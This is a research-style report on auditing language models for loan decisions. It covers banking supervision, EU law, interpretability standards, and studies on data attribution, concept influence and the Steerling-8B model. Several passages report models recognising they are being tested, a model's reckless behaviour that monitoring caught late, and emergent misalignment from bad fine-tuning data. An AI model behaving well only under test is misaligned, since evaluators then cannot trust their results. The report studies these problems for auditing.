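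The problem also occurs outside Anthropic. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Meta's Muse Spark named the evaluators Apollo and METR in its chain of thought and described test scenarios as "classic alignment honeypots".

### What bank supervisors ask for

Banks have validated statistical models for decades, and their supervisors have written down what good validation looks like. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other US regulators in April 2026, divides it into three parts:

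- Conceptual soundness: whether the design, assumptions and choice of data make sense.
- Outcomes analysis: whether the model's predictions match what happened.
- Ongoing monitoring: whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

The regulators also want "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to force changes. A bank that buys a model should validate it even if the vendor withholds the code and data.

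Interpretability appears once in the guidance, under conceptual soundness. The regulators suggest that a bank might use interpretability measures or compare the model with others when evaluating the model's theory is impractical. They don't specify which measures to use or how accurate these must be. They also say that the guidance is not enforceable and that they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may still act against illegal or unsafe practices.

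The guidance has a more basic gap for the bank in our example because it excludes generative AI. It covers a small network that scores mortgage applications, but not a language model doing the same job. The regulators say a bank's own governance should determine the controls for such tools. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

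A separate US rule, Regulation B, requires lenders to tell refused applicants the main reasons. Its official commentary requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered. The commentary doesn't prescribe one method for choosing reasons from a scoring system, but lenders may, for example, compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants or for those who only just passed.

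These can give different answers. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for income and 20 for debt.

| Comparison group | Average points for income | Average points for debt | Applicant's larger shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 30 | 35 | Income (20, against 15 for debt) |
| Applicants who only just passed | 18 | 32 | Debt (12, against 8 for income) |

The choice of comparison group changes which reason comes first, just as the choice of baseline changes a SHAP score. Both calculations are much easier for a scorecard, which awards separate points for each factor, than for a language model.

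### Three questions under EU law

EU law has rules on data, decisions and explanations, but lawmakers have postponed many of them. An amendment to the EU AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026. It delays the duties for many high-risk systems, including those that assess credit, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date for these duties is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

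| Question | What the law requires | Does it apply now? |
|---|---|---|
| Which data? | A public summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model | Yes for models new since August 2025; older ones have until August 2027 |
| Which data? | Checks on the quality of a high-risk system's data, including for bias | For credit, from 2 December 2027 |
| How did it decide? | Documentation, testing and automatic logs for high-risk systems | For credit, from 2 December 2027 |
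| Is the reason true? | Under data protection law, meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision | Yes |
| Is the reason true? | Under Article 86 of the AI Act, an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Doubtful before December 2027 |

The training summary follows an official template, in which developers describe the kinds of data they used, name large public datasets and list the web domains from which they took the most text. The refused applicant could learn from it that a model was trained on text from a particular website, but not what the model learned from that text. The developer of the general-purpose model is responsible for the summary, so a bank that lightly fine-tunes the model on its old loan files normally wouldn't have to list those files.

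The rules for high-risk systems go further and will require developers to test a system against measures and thresholds defined in advance, but developers choose thresholds that suit the system's purpose. Logs must make the system's operation traceable, but no one has to identify the computation behind a decision. For credit scoring, the developer also assesses the system's compliance, without an outside body.

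The strongest rule on explanations already applies. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice decided case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that such a person is entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula isn't enough, but an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the competing interests.

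"Actually applied" in effect requires a faithful explanation, and the court's suggestion closely resembles a counterfactual test. The bank could tell the applicant how much less debt would have got her the loan, and an expert with access to the model could check. But the court didn't say how many altered applications the expert should try, or how often the explanation can be wrong and still be acceptable.

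That right covers only fully automated decisions. Article 86 would also cover cases in which a loan officer makes the final decision using a high-risk system's output. The date it takes effect is less clear, because it is in a different part of the Act from the duties on developers. However, it applies to high-risk systems, and the rules that define that category are among those postponed.

### Standards without a pass mark

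Technical standards could specify what the laws leave open. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that lawmakers delayed the high-risk rules partly so that companies would have the necessary standards and guidelines first, and that work on the European standards continues. Following such a standard will generally be voluntary, but a company that follows one recognised under the Act is presumed to comply.

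Existing guidance and standards mostly describe options. In 2021 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed four principles for explainable AI, one of which is that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached its output, but it set no test for this. NIST's 2023 framework for managing AI risk is voluntary and lets organisations choose their own measures. The 2025 international specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes methods that developers can use to make systems explainable. ISO/IEC 24029-2, from 2023, covers how to choose and apply formal methods to show that a neural network is robust.

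None of these four documents makes one method compulsory for every model or sets a maximum error rate for an explanation. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI is similar, as it lists model organisms as one of several ways to evaluate a model.

Regulators therefore accept many methods as evidence. A bank can cite an interpretability measure, and a developer can cite readings of activations. But regulators haven't named a method whose result is enough to establish which data shaped a decision, what computation produced it, or whether the stated reason for it is true.

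### Can several weak methods make a strong case?

Engineers might find it unremarkable that there is no single accepted method for auditing models, since other industries manage without one. Aircraft inspectors look for cracks by eye, with ultrasound and with electric currents. None of these methods finds every crack, so airlines combine them with safety margins and repeat inspections.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August document that changed the rating, is organised in much this way. It argues from eight main claims, one of which is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive and hidden misalignment. Four kinds of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how Anthropic trained the current models, and the alignment tests. Other claims cover how safeguards would limit the harm if the models were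 misaligned.

Mythos Preview is some evidence for this approach. The 24-hour review missed the reckless behaviour, but monitoring caught it, and Anthropic adjusted the training before giving the model to partners. The monitoring caught it late, though, when the model was already acting on the company's systems.

Aircraft inspectors have tested their instruments on parts with known cracks, so they can estimate how likely each instrument is to find a crack of a given length. Model auditors lack such estimates for natural faults. The closest they can come is to test their methods on language models with deliberately planted behaviours, but nobody knows how well those detection rates carry over to natural faults.

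Combining tests also helps less when they miss the same models. If three tests each miss 20% of dangerous models independently, only 0.2³ = 0.8% escape all three. But if 5% of dangerous models recognise every test and behave well throughout, about 5.8% escape (5% + 95% × 0.8%), and adding similar tests cannot bring that below 5%. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. Anthropic lists as a limitation in its report that awareness of being tested may be more common than it believes.

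A combined case is therefore much stronger when some of its evidence doesn't depend on fooling the model. Such evidence can come from monitoring real use, as long as the model can't easily detect the monitoring, or from training records, which don't depend on how the finished model behaves.

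## Studies that join data, internals and explanations

The refused applicant wants one account that links the bank's old files, the model's computation and the reason given in her letter. Most research covers only one of these. A few recent studies connect two, and one new model comes with tools for all three.

### Shared mathematics, separate checks

Zhang and colleagues argue that input, training data and component attribution are more closely related than one would expect from their separate research communities, because all three rely on the same few techniques.

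| Technique | Parts of the input | Training examples | Parts of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or replace one part and measure | Occlusion | Leave-one-out retraining | Activation patching |
| Average over many subsets | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Estimate the effect from gradients | Plain gradients | Influence functions | Attribution patching |
| Fit a linear formula | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

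Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of many activation patches without running each one. COAR estimates how a model's components contribute to its predictions, much as datamodels do for training examples. This overlap makes it easier for the fields to borrow ideas from each other. Researchers have used second derivatives to score inputs and training data, but hardly ever to score components. Some researchers would still prefer to keep the fields separate, since each has its own goals and its own competing methods to compare.

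The three kinds of score can also be checked in the same way, by removing whatever scored highest and comparing the result with the prediction. But passing all three checks doesn't establish a connection between the things removed. Suppose that blanking out the applicant's postcode, switching off one neuron, and retraining without a folder of old files each raise her margin by 1.5. All three measurements could be correct even if the files didn't create a neuron that reads the postcode. The neuron may respond to her debts, and the files may have made the model harsher on everyone with a middling credit score.

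Testing the story requires measurements across the columns of the table. If the neuron encodes the postcode, changing the postcode should change the neuron's activation. If the files caused it to do so, a model retrained without them should respond less to the postcode at that point in its computation. Zhang and colleagues leave such interactions to future research, along with the question of when the three kinds of attribution support or contradict each other.

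### From training data to one attention head

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used influence functions to find the training text that builds a particular attention head. Let u be the head's own weights and f(u) a number for how well the head does its job. The score of a training example z is

−∇f(u)ᵀ Hᵤ⁻¹ ∇L(z, u)

This is the usual influence formula, with f replacing the query's loss and every derivative taken only with respect to the head's weights. A positive score predicts that more training on z would strengthen the head.

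Most of the experiments concern induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a text mentions "Marta Okafor" and later "Marta" again, an induction head raises the score of "Okafor" as the next word. The researchers measured this by giving the model repeated blocks of random tokens and calculating how much the head's output directly raised the score of the token that had followed the current one last time. The tokens were random so that the model couldn't predict them from familiar phrases.

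They used four models with 14 to 160 million parameters from Pythia, an open model family whose data order and random seeds are public. They scored all the text from the stretch of training in which the heads normally appear. Then they reran that stretch, either ignoring the highest-scoring samples, at most 10% of the total, or inserting extra copies of them. Ignoring these samples slowed the emergence of the heads, and adding copies sped it up. Doing the same with random samples had no such effect.

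The top samples were full of repetition, and included XML, LaTeX, database entries and a meaningless string that repeated the same four letters. This makes sense, since a component that continues patterns helps predict such text. Samples chosen for one induction head also affected the other induction heads, but had much less effect on heads with different functions.

Chen and colleagues describe these samples as necessary for the heads to develop, but their results support a weaker claim. The heads eventually reached similar strengths with or without the selected samples, and they kept developing even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples during part of the training. The selected samples mainly affected when the heads appeared. An auditor who compared only the finished models would have seen little difference, so this kind of test needs copies of the model saved during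 training. Similarly, if the bank deleted the most influential tenth of its old files, it might only delay a bias that the model would also learn from the remaining files.

The researchers then measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the first 50 on average, which indicates how well it uses earlier text. This ability rose and fell with the strength of the induction heads. However, repetitive text might also improve this ability through other components, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden common cause is possible. Switching off the heads in the retrained models would help to settle this, because most of the difference between the models should disappear if the heads are responsible.

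Another experiment suggests that the patterns matter more than the particular documents. A language model analyzed the top samples and wrote programs that generated artificial text with the same structure. Adding this text raised the head scores by 10–16% in all four models by the end of the stretch. For the largest model, patterns taken from the smallest model worked better than patterns taken from the largest (9.8% against 2.6%).

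The method has two limits. It counts only the direct effect of text on the head's weights, but an induction head also depends on an earlier head that attends to the previous token. The method would therefore miss how text that shaped the earlier head contributed to the induction head. The retraining evidence also covers only models with up to 160 million parameters. For two OLMo 2 models, with one and seven billion parameters, the researchers only read the highest-scoring samples to see whether they made sense.

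### From training data to a named concept

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on narrowly bad data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, which they called emergent misalignment. The risky financial advice in Rosser and Lee's filtering experiment had the same effect. It is hard to explain why a model has become malicious by studying an attention head. Runjin Chen and colleagues used concept directions, which they called persona vectors, to monitor and control traits such as "evil" and sycophancy.

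*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) connects concept directions to training data. An ordinary influence function needs a specific answer as its query, so it may favour training examples that happen to share wording with that answer. *Concept Influence* keeps the query q but replaces its loss with v · a(q), where a(q) is the list of activations at one layer and v is the concept direction. If v is the direction for "evil", the score predicts how training on an example changes the strength of "evil" in the activations, rather than the probability of one evil sentence.

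They also show how this formula relates to two much faster methods. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the weights, with a subscript for the text that produced the activations.

1. By the chain rule, the gradient of v · a(q) is J_qᵀv, and the gradient of the training example's loss is J_zᵀg, where g is the derivative of that loss with respect to the activations.
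2. Ignoring curvature, by replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, leaves the score −vᵀJ_qJ_zᵀg.
3. Replacing J_qJ_zᵀ with the identity matrix as well leaves −v · g, which depends only on the direction and the training example.
4. Training pushes the activations from those of the model's current answer y′ towards those of the training answer y, so −g points roughly along a(x, y) − a(x, y′). This gives v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)], called Projection Difference, a formula that the persona vectors paper had already used.
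5. Dropping the model's current answer gives v · a(x, y), called Vector Filter.

The derivation shows what each shortcut leaves out, but not how large the error is. The last step could matter a lot. If a training answer scores 5 on the "evil" direction and the model's own answer already scores 4.8, training on that example will probably teach the model little. Projection Difference scores the example at 0.2, while Vector Filter scores it at 5.

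| Method | Seconds for 1,000 training examples |
|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection Difference | 142 |
| Vector Filter | 57 |

The first two figures exclude the time needed to estimate the curvature, so the real gap is wider. The speedup comes entirely from the shortcuts, and Concept Influence itself is no faster than ordinary influence functions.

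To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models with seven and eight billion parameters on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad halves contained misaligned opinions, insecure code, wrong medical advice or mistakes in school mathematics. They ranked the examples with each method, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked ones and retrained the model. A language model then rated the retrained model's answers for evil or sycophancy.

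Removing the top-ranked examples substantially reduced the bad trait, and training on those examples alone made it stronger. With the insecure code, the model trained on the full mixture had an evil score of only about 1 out of 100, while training on a small, highly ranked part of the same data raised the score about tenfold. Concept Influence outperformed ordinary influence functions on every dataset for both traits. The shortcuts did well when the bad training data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice, but Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes.

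These results fit Rosser and Lee's finding that a probe beat EK-FAC at picking out harmful data. Both experiments used deliberately mixed data, but Kowal and colleagues also tested their methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations, about 2–3% of them toxic. Fine-tuning on all the English conversations raised the model's evil score from 0.5 to 2.3 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score but an evil score of only 0.8. Some of this improvement in safety may come simply from using less data, since the evil score rose with the amount of training data.

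In a further experiment, the researchers made the results easier to read by grouping training examples by the sparse-autoencoder features they activated and adding up each group's influence. The query was an answer about violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks and free speech laws. Ordinary influence functions gave the most weight to groups with labels such as legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence favoured slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. The Concept Influence groups look more relevant, and filtering by them also changed the trait more. But someone had to supply the "evil" direction, and if that direction also captures a blunt tone, the method will find blunt training data too.

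### Back through the preprocessing

Sometimes a training file is influential because it was damaged before training. For example, a bank's software might replace every missing income with zero. The model might learn from those files that applicants from a district with many incomplete forms can't repay, but deleting the files would be the wrong way to fix this.

*PROXAI* (Lazzaro, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for tracing such faults, starting from a bad prediction. SHAP identifies important columns of the data, and influence functions, or a related method that follows the training run, identify important rows. The tool then looks these up in a graph that records how each dataset, row and value was produced, so the user can find the processing step responsible, read its code and test a correction. The full graph is too large to inspect by hand, so the influence scores help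 narrow the search, but they can also send the user to the wrong rows. The tool does not examine the model's internals.

### A model built around named concepts

The methods so far add explanations to a finished model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, instead built a model that has to use named concepts. Their company, Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters that learned by filling in hidden words. Just before the model scores possible output tokens, its activations h pass through a concept layer that splits them into three parts:

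h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for 33,732 known concepts, u is a similar sum for about 100,000 unknown concepts that the model developed for itself, and ε is whatever remains. Each output token y has a fixed list of weights, W_y, and its score is the sum of the products of W_y with the three parts. The score therefore splits exactly:

score(y) = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y

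If the score for "deny" were 2.0, the model might split it into 1.1 from known concepts, 0.7 from unknown ones and 0.2 from the remainder. The 1.1 splits further into contributions from individual known concepts, at most 32 of which are active for any token in the finished model.

The known concepts come from about 500 million tags that a language model attached to passages from 6.6 million documents. Software grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates, and a language model named the resulting groups. A smaller model then marked which concepts appeared in each of about 11 billion passages of training text, and Steerling-8B learned to predict these marks along with the text.

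The explanation is still incomplete, even though the arithmetic is exact. After the final stage of training, about 89% of the output scores, by absolute size, passed through the concepts, but this figure combines known and unknown concepts, and nobody named the unknown ones in advance. The split also explains only the last step. If "debt" contributed 0.9 to a refusal, the layers below determined how active "debt" was, and they are as opaque as those of any other model. A concept can also carry information that its name doesn't suggest, which researchers call concept leakage. For example, the "debt" concept could become more active for applicants from a poor district, and its name would then be misleading even though the reported contribution was correct.

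### Do the labels mean what people think?

Madsen and colleagues tested the concept names on people in two stages. In the first, nine annotators saw the most characteristic words for each of 100 concepts, but not the concept's name. They wrote their own name for each list and rated whether the words formed a recognisable concept. They judged that the words formed one in 55% of responses, were borderline in 27% and were noise in 17%.

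In the second stage, eight annotators rated how well different names fitted the word lists of 34 concepts, without knowing where the names came from.

| Source of the name | Average fit, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| The language model | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |

The language model evidently names word lists well. But the lists came from the labelled text, not from Steerling-8B, so the study can't show that Steerling-8B's internal "debt" concept means debt. To test this, a language model compared each concept's name with the output tokens that the concept promotes most, and rated the match about 3.8 out of 5 on average. This is better evidence about Steerling-8B, though the test would still miss a "debt" concept that promotes words about debt but responds to the district.

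After the main stage of training, the researchers amplified 72 random concepts in Steerling-8B and had a language model rate the resulting text. The concepts appeared somewhat more strongly than when requested in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91 out of 2), but the writing quality was much lower (0.97 against 1.59). About a third of the less common concepts never became active at any strength. Further training, part of which taught the model to respond to such changes, raised the concept score to 1.25 and the quality score to 1.06. So a model can have an exact formula for what each concept contributes and still respond unpredictably when someone changes the concept.

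### What the concept layer costs

Steerling-8B's base version averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests, while six open models of similar size averaged about 58%. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six tests and five other models averaged about 45%. These comparisons don't isolate the concept layer's effect on scores, because the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power and different training data.

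Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without the layer, across a thousandfold range of computing power. They conclude that the layer imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as models scale. Its share of the parameters falls from 89% in a 10-million-parameter model to 4% in Steerling-8B. Removing the remainder ε would have forced every prediction through the concepts, but they kept it because removing it reduced the model's ability too much.

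The model also identifies influential words in the prompt by comparing each word with the hidden-word marker used throughout training. Because the model was trained on this marker, the comparison avoids the distortion that unfamiliar blank fields can cause in deletion tests. It still uses Integrated Gradients, so the limits that Bilodeau and colleagues proved for that method apply even with the better baseline.

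The connection to training data is the weakest of the three. For each passage that Steerling-8B writes, a search tool returns the training passages whose representations are most similar. Madsen and colleagues call this "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". They didn't retrain the model without the retrieved passages, which would take an enormous amount of compute at this scale. Schoenegger and Roth found almost no correlation between similarity-based and gradient-based rankings, so there is little reason to assume that the retrieved passages caused the output. Steerling-8B can therefore show relevant words, concepts and training text for an output, but this doesn't establish that the text produced the concepts.

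### Simple models instead of later explanations

Madsen and colleagues argue for their approach on the grounds that nothing in ordinary training makes probes, sparse autoencoders or written reasoning faithful. They add that sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds find different features, and that even a faithful explanation describes only the model produced by one training run. Fixing the list of concepts before training ensures that explanations from every run use the same concepts, but two models could still rely on "debt" to very different degrees.

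Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who develops interpretable models, goes further in Scallan's interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026). She argues that many important decisions don't need a complicated model. She once tried to predict faults in New York's power grid with an opaque model, and its suggestions for repairs made no sense. When she switched to very simple models, the engineers could understand them and point out mistakes in the models and the data, and the simple models ended up more accurate.

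Loan decisions are one of Rudin's examples. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on events that no one can predict from an application form. This noise makes it hard to tell a simple rule from a complicated one with the available data, so many different models fit about equally well. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. A large set often contains a simple model, and perhaps one that also meets a fairness requirement. Rudin and her collaborators have proved results of this kind under fairly general conditions.

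This is a strong argument against using a language model to decide on mortgages. A bank could refit a scorecard in seconds without the old files, read off the points it gives for debt and check the letter against them. It would still have to check for fields that act as proxies for the district. The argument is much less persuasive for translation or writing software, where no known simple model performs nearly as well. Steerling-8B is aimed at such tasks, and it isn't simple in Rudin's sense, because most of its computation happens below the concept layer. The bank might sensibly let a scorecard make the decision and a language model draft the letter.

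### A joined test on one failure

If the bank keeps its language model, it could test a complete account of one failure. Suppose the model's approval rate is 12 percentage points lower for applicants from one district than for applicants with identical finances elsewhere, and the bank suspects that its old files are the cause.

1. Name the cause. The proposed explanation is that the district counts against applicants. The bank edits the postcode and the employer's address, separately and together, and checks that approvals change as the explanation predicts. CHIVE already automates experiments of this kind.
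2. Alter the matching direction. The bank finds a concept direction for the district using one half of the applications. It removes the direction while the model processes the other half, with random directions as a control. The gap should shrink and other approvals should stay about the same.
3. Find the data. The bank scores its training files by their influence on that direction, then fixes the list of files to remove before seeing any further results.
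4. Retrain without those files, using several random seeds. In separate runs, remove equally many random files, and equally many that mention the district but scored low.
5. Repeat the first two steps on every retrained model.

If the account is right, the gap should shrink, removing the district direction should have less effect, and the explanation should stop predicting decisions. These changes should occur together, but a partial change is also informative.

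| Gap in approvals | Effect of the direction | Possible reading |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks | Shrinks | The results fit the whole account |
| Shrinks | Stays | The files mattered through some other part of the model |
| Stays | Shrinks | Another part of the model took over |
| Stays | Stays | The remaining files teach the same thing, or the scores were wrong |

The direction may be in a different place after retraining, so the bank has to find it again in each model and compare the effects of removing it. Starting every run from the same base model should help. The most influential data may only change how fast something develops, so the bank should also save copies of the model during training and test them.

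Even if everything changes together, the files and the direction could be separate causes of the same gap. Combining the interventions can show whether they are. In this invented example, each intervention alone halves the gap.

| Version of the model | Gap if the files act through the direction | Gap if they act separately |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 points | 12 points |
| Direction removed | 6 | 6 |
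| Retrained without the files | 6 | 6 |
| Both | 6 | 0 |

If the files act only through the direction, removing both the files and the direction has no more effect than removing either one. Backup components could obscure this result, so an intermediate figure such as 3 points would be hard to interpret.

### How errors add up along the chain

A joined account is right only if every link is right. Suppose the bank has named the right cause with probability 0.8, found the right direction with probability 0.7 and found the right files with probability 0.6. If the errors are independent, the whole account is right with probability 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.34, even though each link is probably right.

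The errors may well be dependent, since a wrong cause would tend to lead to a wrong direction and then to the wrong files. With the same three probabilities, the chance that everything is right could range from 0.1, if the errors never coincide, to 0.6, if they always do.

Retraining can recover much of the lost confidence because it tests the links together. If 90% of correct accounts and only 10% of wrong ones passed the joined test, an account with a 0.34 probability of being correct would rise to about 0.82 after passing. If half of the wrong accounts passed, it would rise to only 0.48. Nobody has measured the real pass rates. The bank could estimate them by planting biases in copies of its model and running the test on both true and deliberately false accounts.

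### Which steps researchers have already done

| Work | Names a cause | Changes the internals | Finds data | Retrains without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHIVE | Yes, and tests it with edits | No | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues | No, they start from a known type of head | Only through the training data | Yes | Yes, up to 160 million parameters |
| Kowal and colleagues | They choose a trait in advance | Only through the training data | Yes | Yes, fine-tuning only |
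| Steerling-8B | Reports concepts for each output | Yes, by steering | Similar text only | No |
| PROXAI | Points to columns | No | Yes, and the steps that produced it | The user can test a correction |

Chen and colleagues come closest to following one change from data through internals to behaviour, but they study a general skill rather than an explanation of a decision. Kowal and colleagues retrain on data chosen for its effect on a named concept, then judge success by the model's answers. None of this work applies all five steps of the joined test to a single unwanted decision. The bank's problem would be a practical case for trying this, because the bank has the base model, the old files and a fine-tuning run short enough to repeat dozens of times.
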